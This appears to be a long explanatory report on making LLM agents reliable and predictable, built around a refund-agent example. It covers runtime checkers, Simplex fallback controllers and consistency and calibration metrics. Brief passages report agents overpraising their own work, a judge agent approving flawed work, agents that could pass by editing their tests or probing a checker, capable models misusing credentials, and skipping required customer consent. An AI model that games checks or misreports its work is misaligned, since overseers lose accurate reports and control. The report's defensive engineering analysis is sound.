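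Vercel's agent now has fewer tools, but one of them accepts any command, so a tester has more possible actions to consider than before. Vercel improved results by making fewer choices for a capable model, but GitHub did so by making more. With all 40 of its default tools, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had ignored instructions and made unnecessary calls. GitHub's engineers cut the default set to 13, grouped the rest and built a router to predict which ones a request will need. The smaller set raised success rates by two to five percentage points on coding benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

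Rajasekaran's *Harness design for long-running application development* gives the most careful account of removing structure. Rajasekaran built a scaffold at Anthropic for agents that write whole applications. One agent planned the work, another wrote the code one feature at a time, and a third tested the result by clicking through it. On a request for a video game maker, the three agents cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent using the same model, but their game responded to the player's controls and the single agent's did not.

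Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the scaffold. A drastic cut made the results worse, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. An earlier version had regularly cleared the model's context and started afresh, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the resets could be removed. With Opus 4.6, the agent no longer needed to divide its work into single features. Rajasekaran kept the planner because the agent built less ambitious applications without it. The tester wasted money on jobs that Opus 4.6 did well alone, but it still helped with harder ones.

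These results support the claim that some structure becomes obsolete, sometimes within one generation of models. They give less support to the idea that stronger agents notice their own mistakes. Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was mediocre. Having a separate agent judge the work helped, but only after several rounds of adjustment, because at first the judge would find real faults and approve the work anyway.

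Such accounts are limited as evidence, because engineers who remove a safeguard and regret it have less reason to write a blog post, and Anthropic sells the models that supposedly need less help. The accounts are also not fully independent, because Martin later co-wrote Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which repeats the story of the unnecessary resets. Even Manus, which rebuilt its framework four times, still uses code to restrict which tools its model can choose at each stage.

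The argument also applies only to structure that makes up for a model's weakness. A step that splits a job into smaller pieces is unnecessary once the model can manage the whole job, but a £50 cap on payments is still needed because the shop can still lose money. *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that some security measures also depend on the model being weak. Giving an agent a login with narrow rights assumes that it can't find a harmful use for them, and better models make that assumption less safe. Anthropic therefore kept the login details out of reach of any code the model writes.

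### Work left undone

When an agent can't handle a case, someone else must, or the case goes unresolved. Vercel reports that when its database agent fails, staff lose trust in it and go back to asking analysts. Vercel doesn't say how much time this takes, and companies seldom publish such figures.

As an invented example, suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month. Design A settles 400 and gets 1% of them wrong, while design C settles 950 and gets 3% wrong. At five minutes a case, design A leaves the clerk 50 hours of work and design C about four. If the clerk gets 2% of cases wrong, the shop makes about 16 mistakes a month with design A and 30 with design C. If the clerk gets 5% wrong, the figures are 34 and 31. Design A's lower error rate therefore means fewer mistakes overall only if the clerk is accurate too, and the shop still has to pay for the clerk's extra hours.

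If design A refuses a valid claim because the customer described the fault in an unusual way, she may give up without ever reaching a clerk, and the shop will record the case as settled.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection to their own work that companies might not need to study reliability separately if models keep improving. A model that is always right gives consistent results and can accurately report full confidence. They accept this but call it "practically vacuous", because the models they tested, released up to mid-2026, are still far from perfect on realistic benchmarks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Of two agents with the same imperfect score, one may fail on the same cases every time and the other on different cases in each run.

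The point about harder benchmarks matters little for a company with a fixed job to do, such as handling refund requests. A harder test doesn't make those requests more difficult, so an agent could come very close to perfect accuracy on them.

The gap that Rabanser and colleagues describe between agents' accuracy and their consistency shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. They measure outcome consistency by running each task several times. If a share p of the runs succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the runs all succeed or all fail and 0 when half succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent with overall accuracy a scores 1 if it always fails the same tasks and always succeeds on the rest. Its lowest possible score is (2a − 1)², when every task has the same chance of success. In that case, two runs of the same task disagree with probability 2a(1 − a).

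| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency score | Highest chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 48% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 0.2% |

The score therefore provides a lot of information beyond accuracy when accuracy is 60%, but very little when it is 99%. On this measure, the objection is nearly right well before accuracy is perfect.

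The shop can also reduce scattered failures by running the agent three times on each case and taking the majority decision. If each run has an independent 10% chance of error, this cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If the chance is 1%, the rate falls to about 0.03%. Voting doesn't help an agent that always fails on the same cases. It also triples the cost, and the shop must hold back any payment until all three runs have finished. A fixed set of failures is useful only once somebody has found the pattern, and at 99.9% accuracy the shop would have to check about 10,000 cases to collect ten failures.

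Higher accuracy weakens other parts of the reply less. If an agent is right 99% of the time and states 99% confidence in every decision, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help the clerk find the one decision in 100 that is wrong. Accuracy can also fall when the work changes. And no shop could know that its agent was perfect, because a clean test record only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

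Accuracy doesn't measure harm either. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, each successful 80% of the time. One sometimes misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. Raising both success rates to 99% would make the deletions rarer, but they would still be permanent.

Companies may also respond to better accuracy by giving agents more work and checking less of it. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, yet unacceptable on its own. If a shop gives that agent 1,000 refund requests, it makes 100 mistakes, and a clerk can catch many of them. If the shop waits until the agent is right 99% of the time, then gives it 10,000 requests and stops checking, the agent still makes 100 mistakes, and all reach customers.

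## The case for putting a capable model inside fixed limits

A shop can let the strongest model available work out what a customer wants from a muddled letter, and leave the payment to a few lines of ordinary, readable code. People who favour this arrangement think a shop doesn't have to choose between a simple agent and a capable one.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl defend a version of this position in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026). They think we should ask which differences between two runs of a language model affect the next step, rather than whether the runs match. Two letters to the customer with the cracked kettle can use different words without harm, but a difference in the amount paid matters.

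### Four places to put the limits

The most familiar design is a workflow like design B, in which testers can examine each model call on its own. Suppose one call only answers "yes", "no" or "unclear" when asked whether a photograph shows damage. Code can reject any other answer, although it can't tell whether a "yes" is true. The shop can test the call on 500 photographs that a clerk has already labelled and measure how often the model agrees with the clerk, without running the rest of the system.

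A model can also do its work before the system goes live. An October 2026 opinion piece in Observer describes this approach at Campfire, a company that builds AI software for accounting. A business may need to categorise the same Uber charge 500 times and generally wants the same answer each time. Campfire used to ask a model to work out each answer, but increasingly it asks the model to write a program in Python or SQL that applies a set of rules to the records. People can test the program and then run it unchanged, and it gives the same result for the same data.

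This makes the whole decision testable as ordinary software and changes the pattern of errors. A model that categorises each charge with 99% accuracy would get about five of the 500 wrong, and nobody could predict which ones. A program with a wrong rule could get all 500 wrong, but an accountant is more likely to notice that and can correct it with one change. The Observer piece concedes that generated code can contain errors and that the business rules can be wrong. The program also can't handle a charge that its rules don't cover. If engineers ask the model to write it again, they have a new program to test. A model could write design A's date and price rules for refunds in the same way, but the resulting program still couldn't interpret the customer's letter.

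Campfire has a stake in the approach, and the piece gives no error rates from before and after the change. It also reports that a small model trained for Campfire's work was slightly more accurate than leading commercial models, at roughly 2% of the cost. That model may be less capable in general, but apparently not at accounting.

Restricted tools leave the model free to choose its steps but make some actions impossible. The shop could give design C a database login that can only read, and a payment tool that refuses any refund above £50 and any that would take the day's total above £2,000. Testers can check these limits without running the model, for example by requesting a refund of £50.01 and confirming that the tool refuses it. The results still hold after the supplier replaces the model. Even if fraudsters write every message that the model reads, the shop can't lose more than £2,000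 a day through that tool. Coding agents often have such restrictions. Mandl and colleagues give the example of GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on an isolated branch of the code and can't approve its own changes.

A spending cap treats every £40 payment alike, but a checker can look up whether the customer ever paid £40. The checker is a small fixed program that reviews each action the model proposes, and only the proposals it accepts take effect. Control engineers worked out a detailed version of this idea long before anyone built agents from language models.

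### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the idea in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Engineers wanted the performance of advanced control software but couldn't verify that it was safe. One remedy was to have several teams write the same program independently and let the system follow the majority. Foo's slides on the article, of the same name, summarise Sha's objection that budgets are finite, so each extra version takes effort away from the others.

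Sha illustrated this with a formula for reliability. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides, gives it as R = e^(−kCt/E), where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it, t is how long it must run and k is a constant. If three teams split one budget equally, each program's reliability is the cube of what a single team could achieve with the whole budget. If the single team's program would work 90% of the time, each of the three works 73% of the time, and the majority is right only about 82% of the time, even if their faults are independent.

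Suppose the engineers spend half of the budget on the complex program and half on a backup that is a tenth as complex. By the same formula, the complex program works 81% of the time and the backup about 98%. If a perfect test detects every failure of the complex program and switches to the backup, the whole system works 99.6% of the time. If the test catches only half of the failures, the system works about 90% of the time, which is no better than one team writing one program. The numbers are only illustrative, because Sha chose the formula to fit his assumptions about how bugs arise, but they show how much the system's reliability depends on the test.

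Sometimes a nearly perfect test is easy to write. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses the example of sorting a list. Engineers can verify bubble sort, which is simple and slow, but not a faster, more complicated program. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through verified code that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any item. That code then goes through the list once to check its order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts it instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, because checking a list's order is much easier than sorting it.

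A command to an aircraft's controls is harder to judge, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's software instead checks whether the system would stay within its margin of stability if the command went ahead. If it might not, the software rejects the command. Otherwise, Sha writes, "we give it the benefit of doubt". Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

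*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines that range more exactly. A state of the system is *admissible* if it meets every safety constraint and operating limit. It is *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Every recoverable state is admissible, but there are some admissible states from which the simple controller can't prevent a violation. Crenshaw's dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), which Sha supervised, gives the example of a car that hasn't hit anything but is three metres from a wall and moving towards it at three metres per second, so it will hit the wall in a second.

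The simple controller therefore has to take over well before the wall. Suppose it can only brake, and braking slows the car by three metres per second every second. The car then needs 1.5 metres to stop. If the software checks its position every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 0.3 metres between checks. Suppose the position estimate can also be wrong by 0.25 metres. The brakes should then take over when the car appears to be 2.05 metres from the wall, which is the sum of these three distances. Foo explains that for systems with more variables, Sha used control theory to find the largest ellipsoid of states from which the simple controller would always return the system to its target, and switched controllers at the ellipsoid's edge.

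### What the takeover requires

The architecture still requires verification. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that moves most of the verification burden to the backup controller, the monitor and the logic that chooses between controllers. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the switching logic run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs in time.

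In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks made while the system runs can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. The backup can therefore be complicated, but engineers must still get the checks right. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

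The monitor must also be able to detect the danger. Crenshaw describes an experiment with an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a moving cart. Developers could upload untested controllers while the pendulum was running, and a simple controller took over if the rod left its stability envelope. A faulty sensor could still have let the rod fall. Crenshaw concludes that such a system can protect only properties it can monitor, and only against faults its developers anticipated. Engineers also need to know which states the system can recover from. According to Foo, chemical plants typically have no precise mathematical model, so engineers might have to find the safe region by experiment.

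A refund desk is easier to control than an aircraft in one respect, because its simple controller can stop, whereas an aircraft can't pause in the air. If the model's proposal is doubtful or takes too long, the code can withhold the money and pass the case to the clerk, and the customer loses only some time. But the check has to come before the payment, because the shop may never recover money paid to a fraudster.

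### A checker for refunds

Suppose design C's model reads a customer's letter, looks at her photograph and proposes to pay £30 to a particular card for a particular order. The checker ignores the letter and the model's explanation. It looks up the order itself and applies three tests.

| Test | The proposal passes only if |
|---|---|
| Identity | The order belongs to the customer who is signed in, and the money goes to the card that paid for it |
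| Amount | The refund is above zero, at most £50, and no more than the customer paid minus any earlier refunds on the order |
| Policy | The order is under 30 days old, and the shop accepts returns of that kind of item |

If all three pass, the code makes the payment. Otherwise, the case goes to the clerk.

This program is small enough to test exhaustively. If it accepts only whole numbers of pence up to £1,000, there are 100,000 possible amounts and about as many possible values for the sum still refundable on the order. There are also three yes-or-no facts, with eight combinations: whether the order is the customer's, whether the card matches and whether the policy allows a refund. That makes about 80 billion cases, which a computer running a million a second could finish in about 22 hours. A one-line program can then search the results for an approved refund above £50, so no clerk has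 to judge them. If it finds none, the shop knows that the checker never approves a refund above the cap. This is much better than a 95% confidence limit on the failure rate, and it holds whatever a fraudster writes and whichever model the shop uses.

The shop benefits from this guarantee only if every payment has to go through the checker. The order records and the code that turns a date into "under 30 days" must also be correct. If the model proposes the same £30 refund twice at almost the same moment, two copies of the checker may each find £30 still refundable and approve it. Testing one proposal at a time would never reveal this fault. To prevent it, the programmer has to lock the order's record until each decision and any payment are complete.

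Testing cannot extend the guarantee to "the right refund". Suppose the customer's kettle is undamaged and she has sent a photograph of someone else's damaged one. The proposal has the correct order, card and price, so it passes. Like design A's rules, the checker has no information about the kettle's condition, so none of the 80 billion cases tests for it. In Sha's sorting example, by contrast, the list contains everything needed to check whether it is in order.

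The checker also can't catch valid claims that the model wrongly rejects, because there is no payment to check. The shop could send every refusal to the clerk, but that would bring back much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

### Which results to check, and when

Mandl and colleagues generalize this pattern into a method they call a Deterministic Envelope. The process starts from an accepted state, such as the shop's current records. The model can then work in any way, but everything it produces is a draft until it passes an exit check. Before the run, engineers decide which properties of the result matter and what conditions they must meet. The check accepts a result y when its relevant properties, written π(y), meet those conditions. Two results y and y′ count as equivalent when π(y) = π(y′), even if they differ in other ways.

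One example is a coding agent that must make a payment system reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers). The result must meet seven conditions, including passing all existing tests, adding no unapproved software library and changing files in only one folder. In one run, the agent writes the validation itself and passes. In another, it uses an unapproved library, and the check rejects its code even though it may work. A further run produces different code with the same relevant properties, and the check accepts it as equivalent. The agent can't edit the tests used to judge its work, because a model that can change the criteria can pass without doing the job.

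The method depends on choosing the right properties to check. If no property specifies whether the system should accept IBANs in lowercase letters, two accepted programs may treat the same number differently. The refund checker has a similar gap. It examines the payment but not the letter, so the model could propose a correct £30 refund and also promise the customer a £20 voucher that the shop doesn't offer.

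Mandl and colleagues recommend different checks depending on how easy a result is to judge and whether anyone can undo it.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Give the model wide freedom and accept results automatically | Accept results, then review them or a sample of them |
| Irreversible | Give the model little freedom and check strictly before the action | Require a person's approval, or don't use a model in the live process |

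A refund belongs in two places in this table. It is easy to check whether the amount is within the cap but hard to check whether the kettle was cracked, and the payment may be irreversible. If the shop followed the table literally, a person would have to approve every refund. The shop can reasonably decide against that, because the cap makes each mistake affordable even if nobody can undo it. The size of the possible loss therefore deserves as much attention as reversibility.

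The paper is conceptual, and Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their method improves real software development. They cite measurements by Dhage, who found that checking an agent's plan against a fixed format before any tool call made most configurations fully reproducible, while several other controls had mixed effects when used alone. Mandl and colleagues accept that reproducible results can still be wrong.

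### Mistakes that the limits allow

Some harms are hard to express as rules. A program can confirm that a letter states the right amount, but it can't easily check whether the letter is insulting or misleads the customer about their rights. The shop could restrict the model to approved templates, which would make the letters safe but much less helpful. It could also have the clerk read every letter, which would take up the clerk's time.

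Other mistakes stay within the rules. If the model approves 20 false claims of £40 each in a month, the shop loses £800 even though the checker has worked as intended. Lowering the cap to £30 would block those payments, along with every honest claim between £30 and £50. Fraudsters can also learn the cap and submit many claims just below it. The daily limit of £2,000 restricts how much the shop can lose each day, but once fraudsters have used it up, honest customers have to wait for the clerk or until the next day.

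Tighter checks can also interrupt good work. Control engineers have the same problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that passes some information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary takeovers. A refund system could similarly tell the model why the checker rejected a proposal, so the model could correct a mistyped order number without the case going to the clerk. That would help an honest model finish more cases, but it would also give any model repeated attempts to find a proposal that passes, whether or not the refund is deserved.

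The checker may also grow as developers add exceptions. A customer who returns a gift should perhaps receive a voucher, because someone else paid for it. Other customers pay partly with loyalty points or in a foreign currency. Each exception is reasonable, but ten more yes-or-no conditions would multiply the 80 billion cases by 1,024, and the 22-hour test would take about 2.6 years. Testers could save time by testing unrelated conditions separately, but exceptions often affect each other, as when someone returns a gift that the giver bought partly with points.

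A company might instead use a second model as the checker. Mandl and colleagues point out that some coding tools already let a model approve actions, which makes the check probabilistic. They leave open the question of when such a check can still reliably contain the agent's errors. The second model may catch mistakes that no short rule could describe, but testers would have to estimate its failure rate from samples, as they do for the agent. The shop can keep its checker short by sending gift returns and other exceptions to the clerk, but this takes up the clerk's time, as design A does.

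## How predictability is measured

Two people can disagree about how predictable a refund agent is because one compares its decisions and the other compares its steps. The most useful comparison depends on what someone needs to foresee. An auditor needs to reconstruct how the agent reached a decision, while an accountant needs to know what the agent will cost. An engineer who has just changed the model's instructions needs to know whether anything broke, and the clerk who takes over difficult cases needs to know which ones those are. Rabanser and colleagues define measures that meet most of these needs, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

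### Repeated outputs and decisions

The strictest test is to run the agent several times on the same input and compare the outputs character by character. Language models can pass it if the work is narrow enough. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gave two models 50 cases of matching financial records and ran each case eight times, in a workflow that required the same four tool calls every time. One model formatted its answers wrongly in one case. In every other case, the decision, wording and tool calls were identical in all eight runs.

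Requiring outputs to match exactly is usually too strict for a refund agent, since a changed comma in the letter to the customer counts as a mismatch just as a changed payment does. Testers can instead compare only the decision, such as pay, refuse or pass to the clerk. They can report *agreement*, the share of runs that gave the most common decision, averaged over the cases, or *unanimity*, the share of cases in which every run gave the same decision. If four of five runs pay the customer and one refuses, agreement on that case is 80%, but the case isn't unanimous.

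Both scores depend on the number of runs. Suppose each run independently has a 90% chance of paying and a 10% chance of refusing. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. With three runs, agreement can't fall below a third, because at least one run always matches the most common decision. So comparing agents is fair only if testers ran each one the same number of times. Neither score measures whether the decision was right.

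### Repeated steps

Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's steps in two ways, one of which uses the mix of actions. They calculate the share of each type of action in each run, such as looking up an order or sending an email, then compare every pair of runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares in two runs and M is their average, the divergence is ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), summed over the types of action. It is 0 when the shares are the same and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common.

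The order of actions in two runs is compared using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. This number is divided by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is 1 minus the average over all pairs of runs and all tasks.

Design C is the refund agent that picks its own steps. Suppose that in one run it checks the order record and the courier's tracking page, pays the customer and sends an email. Two other runs on the same message would compare with that run as follows.

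| Other run | Score for action mix | Score for action order |
|---|---|---|
| Courier, order record, payment, email | 1 | 0.5 |
| Order record, payment, email | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The run that skips the courier check scores higher for order than the run that swaps the two lookups, because it takes only one deletion to match the sequences. But skipping the check could mean paying a false claim, while swapping the lookups is probably harmless. Both scores also use only the type of action, so a £30 refund to the customer's card counts as the same action as a £300 refund to a stranger's card.

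An agent's predictability can look very different depending on whether it is measured by the agent's decisions or by its steps. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs on two sets of invented financial cases. In the compliance cases, the agent investigated a suspicious transaction and decided whether to dismiss it, investigate further or escalate it. In the data cases, it examined a faulty record and decided whether to fix it automatically, escalate it or quarantine it. The study covered 12 combinations of model and task.

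| Model and task | Runs per case | Unanimous decision | Same set of tools in every run | Same tool order in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Granite 3.3, compliance | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the data cases, Claude Sonnet 4 looks fairly predictable from its decisions alone but unpredictable from its logs. On the compliance cases, it always used the same tools, and only their order or the number of repeats changed. In three cases, GPT-OSS used tools in the same order but reached different decisions, so checking the steps doesn't replace checking the decision. Granite's perfect scores are misleading because it never called a tool.

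One of the data cases contained a negative price. Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined the record in all three runs, but called the tool that passes a case to a person in only one of them. That difference would have mattered to someone waiting to review the record, although the log doesn't record whether the handover succeeded.

The agreement on decisions may be partly artificial. When the test software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, which for the data cases was "quarantine". The logs don't show when it did this. They also list Claude's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, as zero, but the requests left it out, so the model ran on the supplier's default. Nobody assessed whether the changed steps did any harm.

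*DFAH-Bench* is a follow-up with newer models and better records. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the 100 cases, and excluded cases with unreadable decisions instead of filling them in. Agreement on the decision was 95% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement on the order of tools was 69% and 67%. When the comparison also included each tool's inputs and outputs, agreement fell to 52% and 45%, not far above the minimum of 33% for three runs.

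Some of that extra variation matters more than the rest. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. But in one run it searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different term and found nothing, while the searches in the other two runs found a record of 50 similar cases. It also worded its reason for escalating differently in each run. An exact comparison counts that as a difference, but few auditors would.

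Averages can hide the cases an auditor most needs to see. Qwen 2.5 7B, an older model, was consistent across runs 99.6% of the time in both its decisions and the order of its tool calls. In one case, it recorded a decision to fix the problem automatically in all eight runs, but in one of them it stopped before calling the tool that applies the fix.

An auditor therefore needs the tool names, inputs and results for each case, and some assurance that the record is complete. Khatchadourian tested the effect of missing calls by deleting either the first call or all calls from the records of 48 runs. Agreement remained perfect, because the same calls were missing from every run. A check for required tools detected the deletions in only half of the runs, because the cases in the other half didn't require any tools. Comparing the records with a separate log, written as each tool finished, revealed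 all the deletions. A team that expects an audit should keep such a log.

### Repeated costs

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which suppliers charge) and three tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request. To measure this variation, they take each resource, such as money, time or number of calls, and divide the standard deviation of the amount used by its mean. They average the results across resources, and the score is e raised to minus that average. If five runs of a refund case cost 2p, 2p, 2p, 2p and 12p, the mean and standard deviation are both 4p, so the score for money alone is e⁻¹, or 0.37.

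The score would be the same if the runs cost £2 and £12 instead, and an agent that always costs £50 a case would score a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues also count only successful runs, so that failures don't distort the comparison. That makes sense for comparing models, but an accountant also has to pay for failed runs, such as one in which the agent repeats the same search for an hour and then gives up.

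Variation between single cases may matter less to a budget than it seems. If the shop handles 1,000 requests a month and each costs 4p on average, with a standard deviation of 4p, the monthly bill averages £40 with a standard deviation of about £1.26. Expensive and cheap cases largely cancel out if they are independent, but a fault that sends every case into repeated retries would raise the whole bill. An accountant should therefore look at the average cost over all runs, including failures, and ask the engineers to set a spending limit on each case.

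### Success on every try

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and both succeed in 60% of their runs. The steady agent always solves the same six tasks and fails the other four, while the erratic agent solves each task three times out of five.

The two agents differ sharply in outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Rabanser and colleagues derive the formula by dividing the variance of the result, p(1 − p), by its largest possible value, 0.25, and subtracting that from 1. For the steady agent, p is either 1 or 0, so every task scores 1. For the erratic agent, p is 0.6, so every task scores 0.04.

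*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If c of n runs of a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. There are three ways to choose two of the erratic agent's successes and ten ways to choose two of its runs, so its pass^2 is 0.3. Squaring its observed success rate would give 0.36, but squaring overestimates pass^2 on average when the rate comes from only a few runs.

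An older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k runs. The erratic agent's pass@2 is 0.9, because only one of the ten possible pairs of its runs consists of two failures.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| pass^2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| pass^3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| pass@2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

An erratic agent can beat a steady one on pass@2, which counts a task as solved if at least one of two attempts succeeds, and still lose on pass^2, which requires both to succeed. Pass@k, the same measure for k attempts, suits a programmer who can run automated tests on several attempts and keep one that works. It is a poor measure for an agent that issues refunds, because nobody can tell which attempt was right and the first may already have sent the money.

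An agent that always fails has an outcome consistency of 1 but a pass^k of 0, because pass^k mixes consistency with accuracy. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, separates the two by dividing pass^k by the success rate on a single try. For two tries, the result is 1 for the steady agent and 0.5 for the erratic one. An agent that always fails gets no score, since the calculation would divide by zero.

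Yao and colleagues tested agents at a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with a language model playing the customer. A program compared the database at the end of each conversation with the single correct outcome. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on one try but less than 25% on all eight tries. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them. GPT-4o must therefore have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others, which we couldn't have learned from its one-try success rate alone.

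The database check can pass an agent that broke the rules during the task. Yao and colleagues mention an agent that returns an item without getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. Pan, Hong and Xie are stricter and count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. The answer key can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24.

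Running each task only a few times can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a true outcome consistency of 0, but with five runs per task it will score 0.2 on average, because by chance it will succeed more often on some tasks than on others.

Both pass^k and outcome consistency measure repeated attempts at the same task, but a shop's customers seldom repeat a task. If two customers each bring one of the ten tasks at random, the chance that both get the right result is 36% with either agent. Over a month of such requests, the two agents would make about the same number of mistakes. The steady agent's advantage is that it always fails the same four tasks, so the shop can send those to the clerk, like the gift-card orders in the earlier example.

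Steadiness also makes regression tests much easier. Engineers repeat these tests after a change to find out whether it broke anything. Suppose an engineer runs the ten tasks twice without changing anything. The steady agent gives the same ten results both times, but with the erratic agent, an average of 2.4 tasks will appear to have broken and another 2.4 to have been fixed. An engineer can investigate a single new failure by the steady agent, but would need many runs of each task to notice that the erratic agent had become worse.

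Regression test results need to be compared task by task, because a new version that breaks three tasks and fixes three others has the same accuracy as the old one. Rabanser and colleagues' test of rewordings compares only overall accuracy. It divides accuracy on the reworded requests by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. An agent would therefore get a perfect score if rewording made it fail three tasks it had solved before and solve three it had failed.

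### Stated confidence

The clerk who takes over difficult cases needs a warning about each one. An agent can give that warning by stating its confidence, which Rabanser and colleagues score in three ways.

*Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches the success rate. Cases are sorted into bins by confidence, and the score is 1 minus the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. *Discrimination* is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence. The *Brier score* is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0.

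Suppose three agents each handle 100 refund cases and get 90 right.

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.59 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 30% | 0.93 | 1 | 0.99 |

The discrimination of 0.5 uses the usual convention of counting a tie as half. Rabanser and colleagues print a formula that counts ties as zero, which would give that agent a score of 0.

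Suppose two agents each handle 100 cases and make ten mistakes, and a clerk has time to check ten cases from each. The first agent always reports 90% confidence, so the clerk can only pick cases at random and will find one mistake on average. The second reports 50% confidence on its ten mistakes and 60% on the other cases. It badly underestimates its accuracy, but the clerk can find all ten mistakes by checking the cases with the lowest confidence. For this kind of handover, the measure to use is discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes. The Brier score ranks the first agent higher, even though the second is more useful to the clerk. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless describe the Brier score as a holistic measure and use it as their overall score for predictability.

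Calibration matters more when a company sets a fixed confidence threshold. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team that blocks changes to its software whenever a reviewing agent is more than 85% confident of a bug. If the agent is right in only 55% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, the team will block dozens of sound changes.

The Brier score also rises with accuracy, even if the agent gives no useful warnings. An agent that always states its own average success rate p scores 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.76 at 60% accuracy, 0.91 at 90% and 0.99 at 99%. Someone who favours capable agents could therefore cite a better predictability score when only the success rate had improved. One remedy is to compare the average squared error with p(1 − p), the error from stating the average every time. With 90% accuracy, an agent that always reports 90% does not improve on that figure, while one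 that reports 95% on the tasks it completes and 30% on those it fails reduces it by 88%.

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing a task. By then a refund agent may have sent the money, so a clerk can use a low rating to stop a wrong refund only if the shop holds payments back.

### Forecasts by people and other models

A forecast made before the agent starts would let the shop send a risky case straight to the clerk. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes that researchers study such forecasts in their own right. Its example is six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average success rate of 62.5%. One car's results depend on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is. The results of two more depend on both, and those of the last two follow no simple pattern. A passenger who knows the route can decide when to trust the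 car that does worse on winding roads, but has no such guide for the last two.

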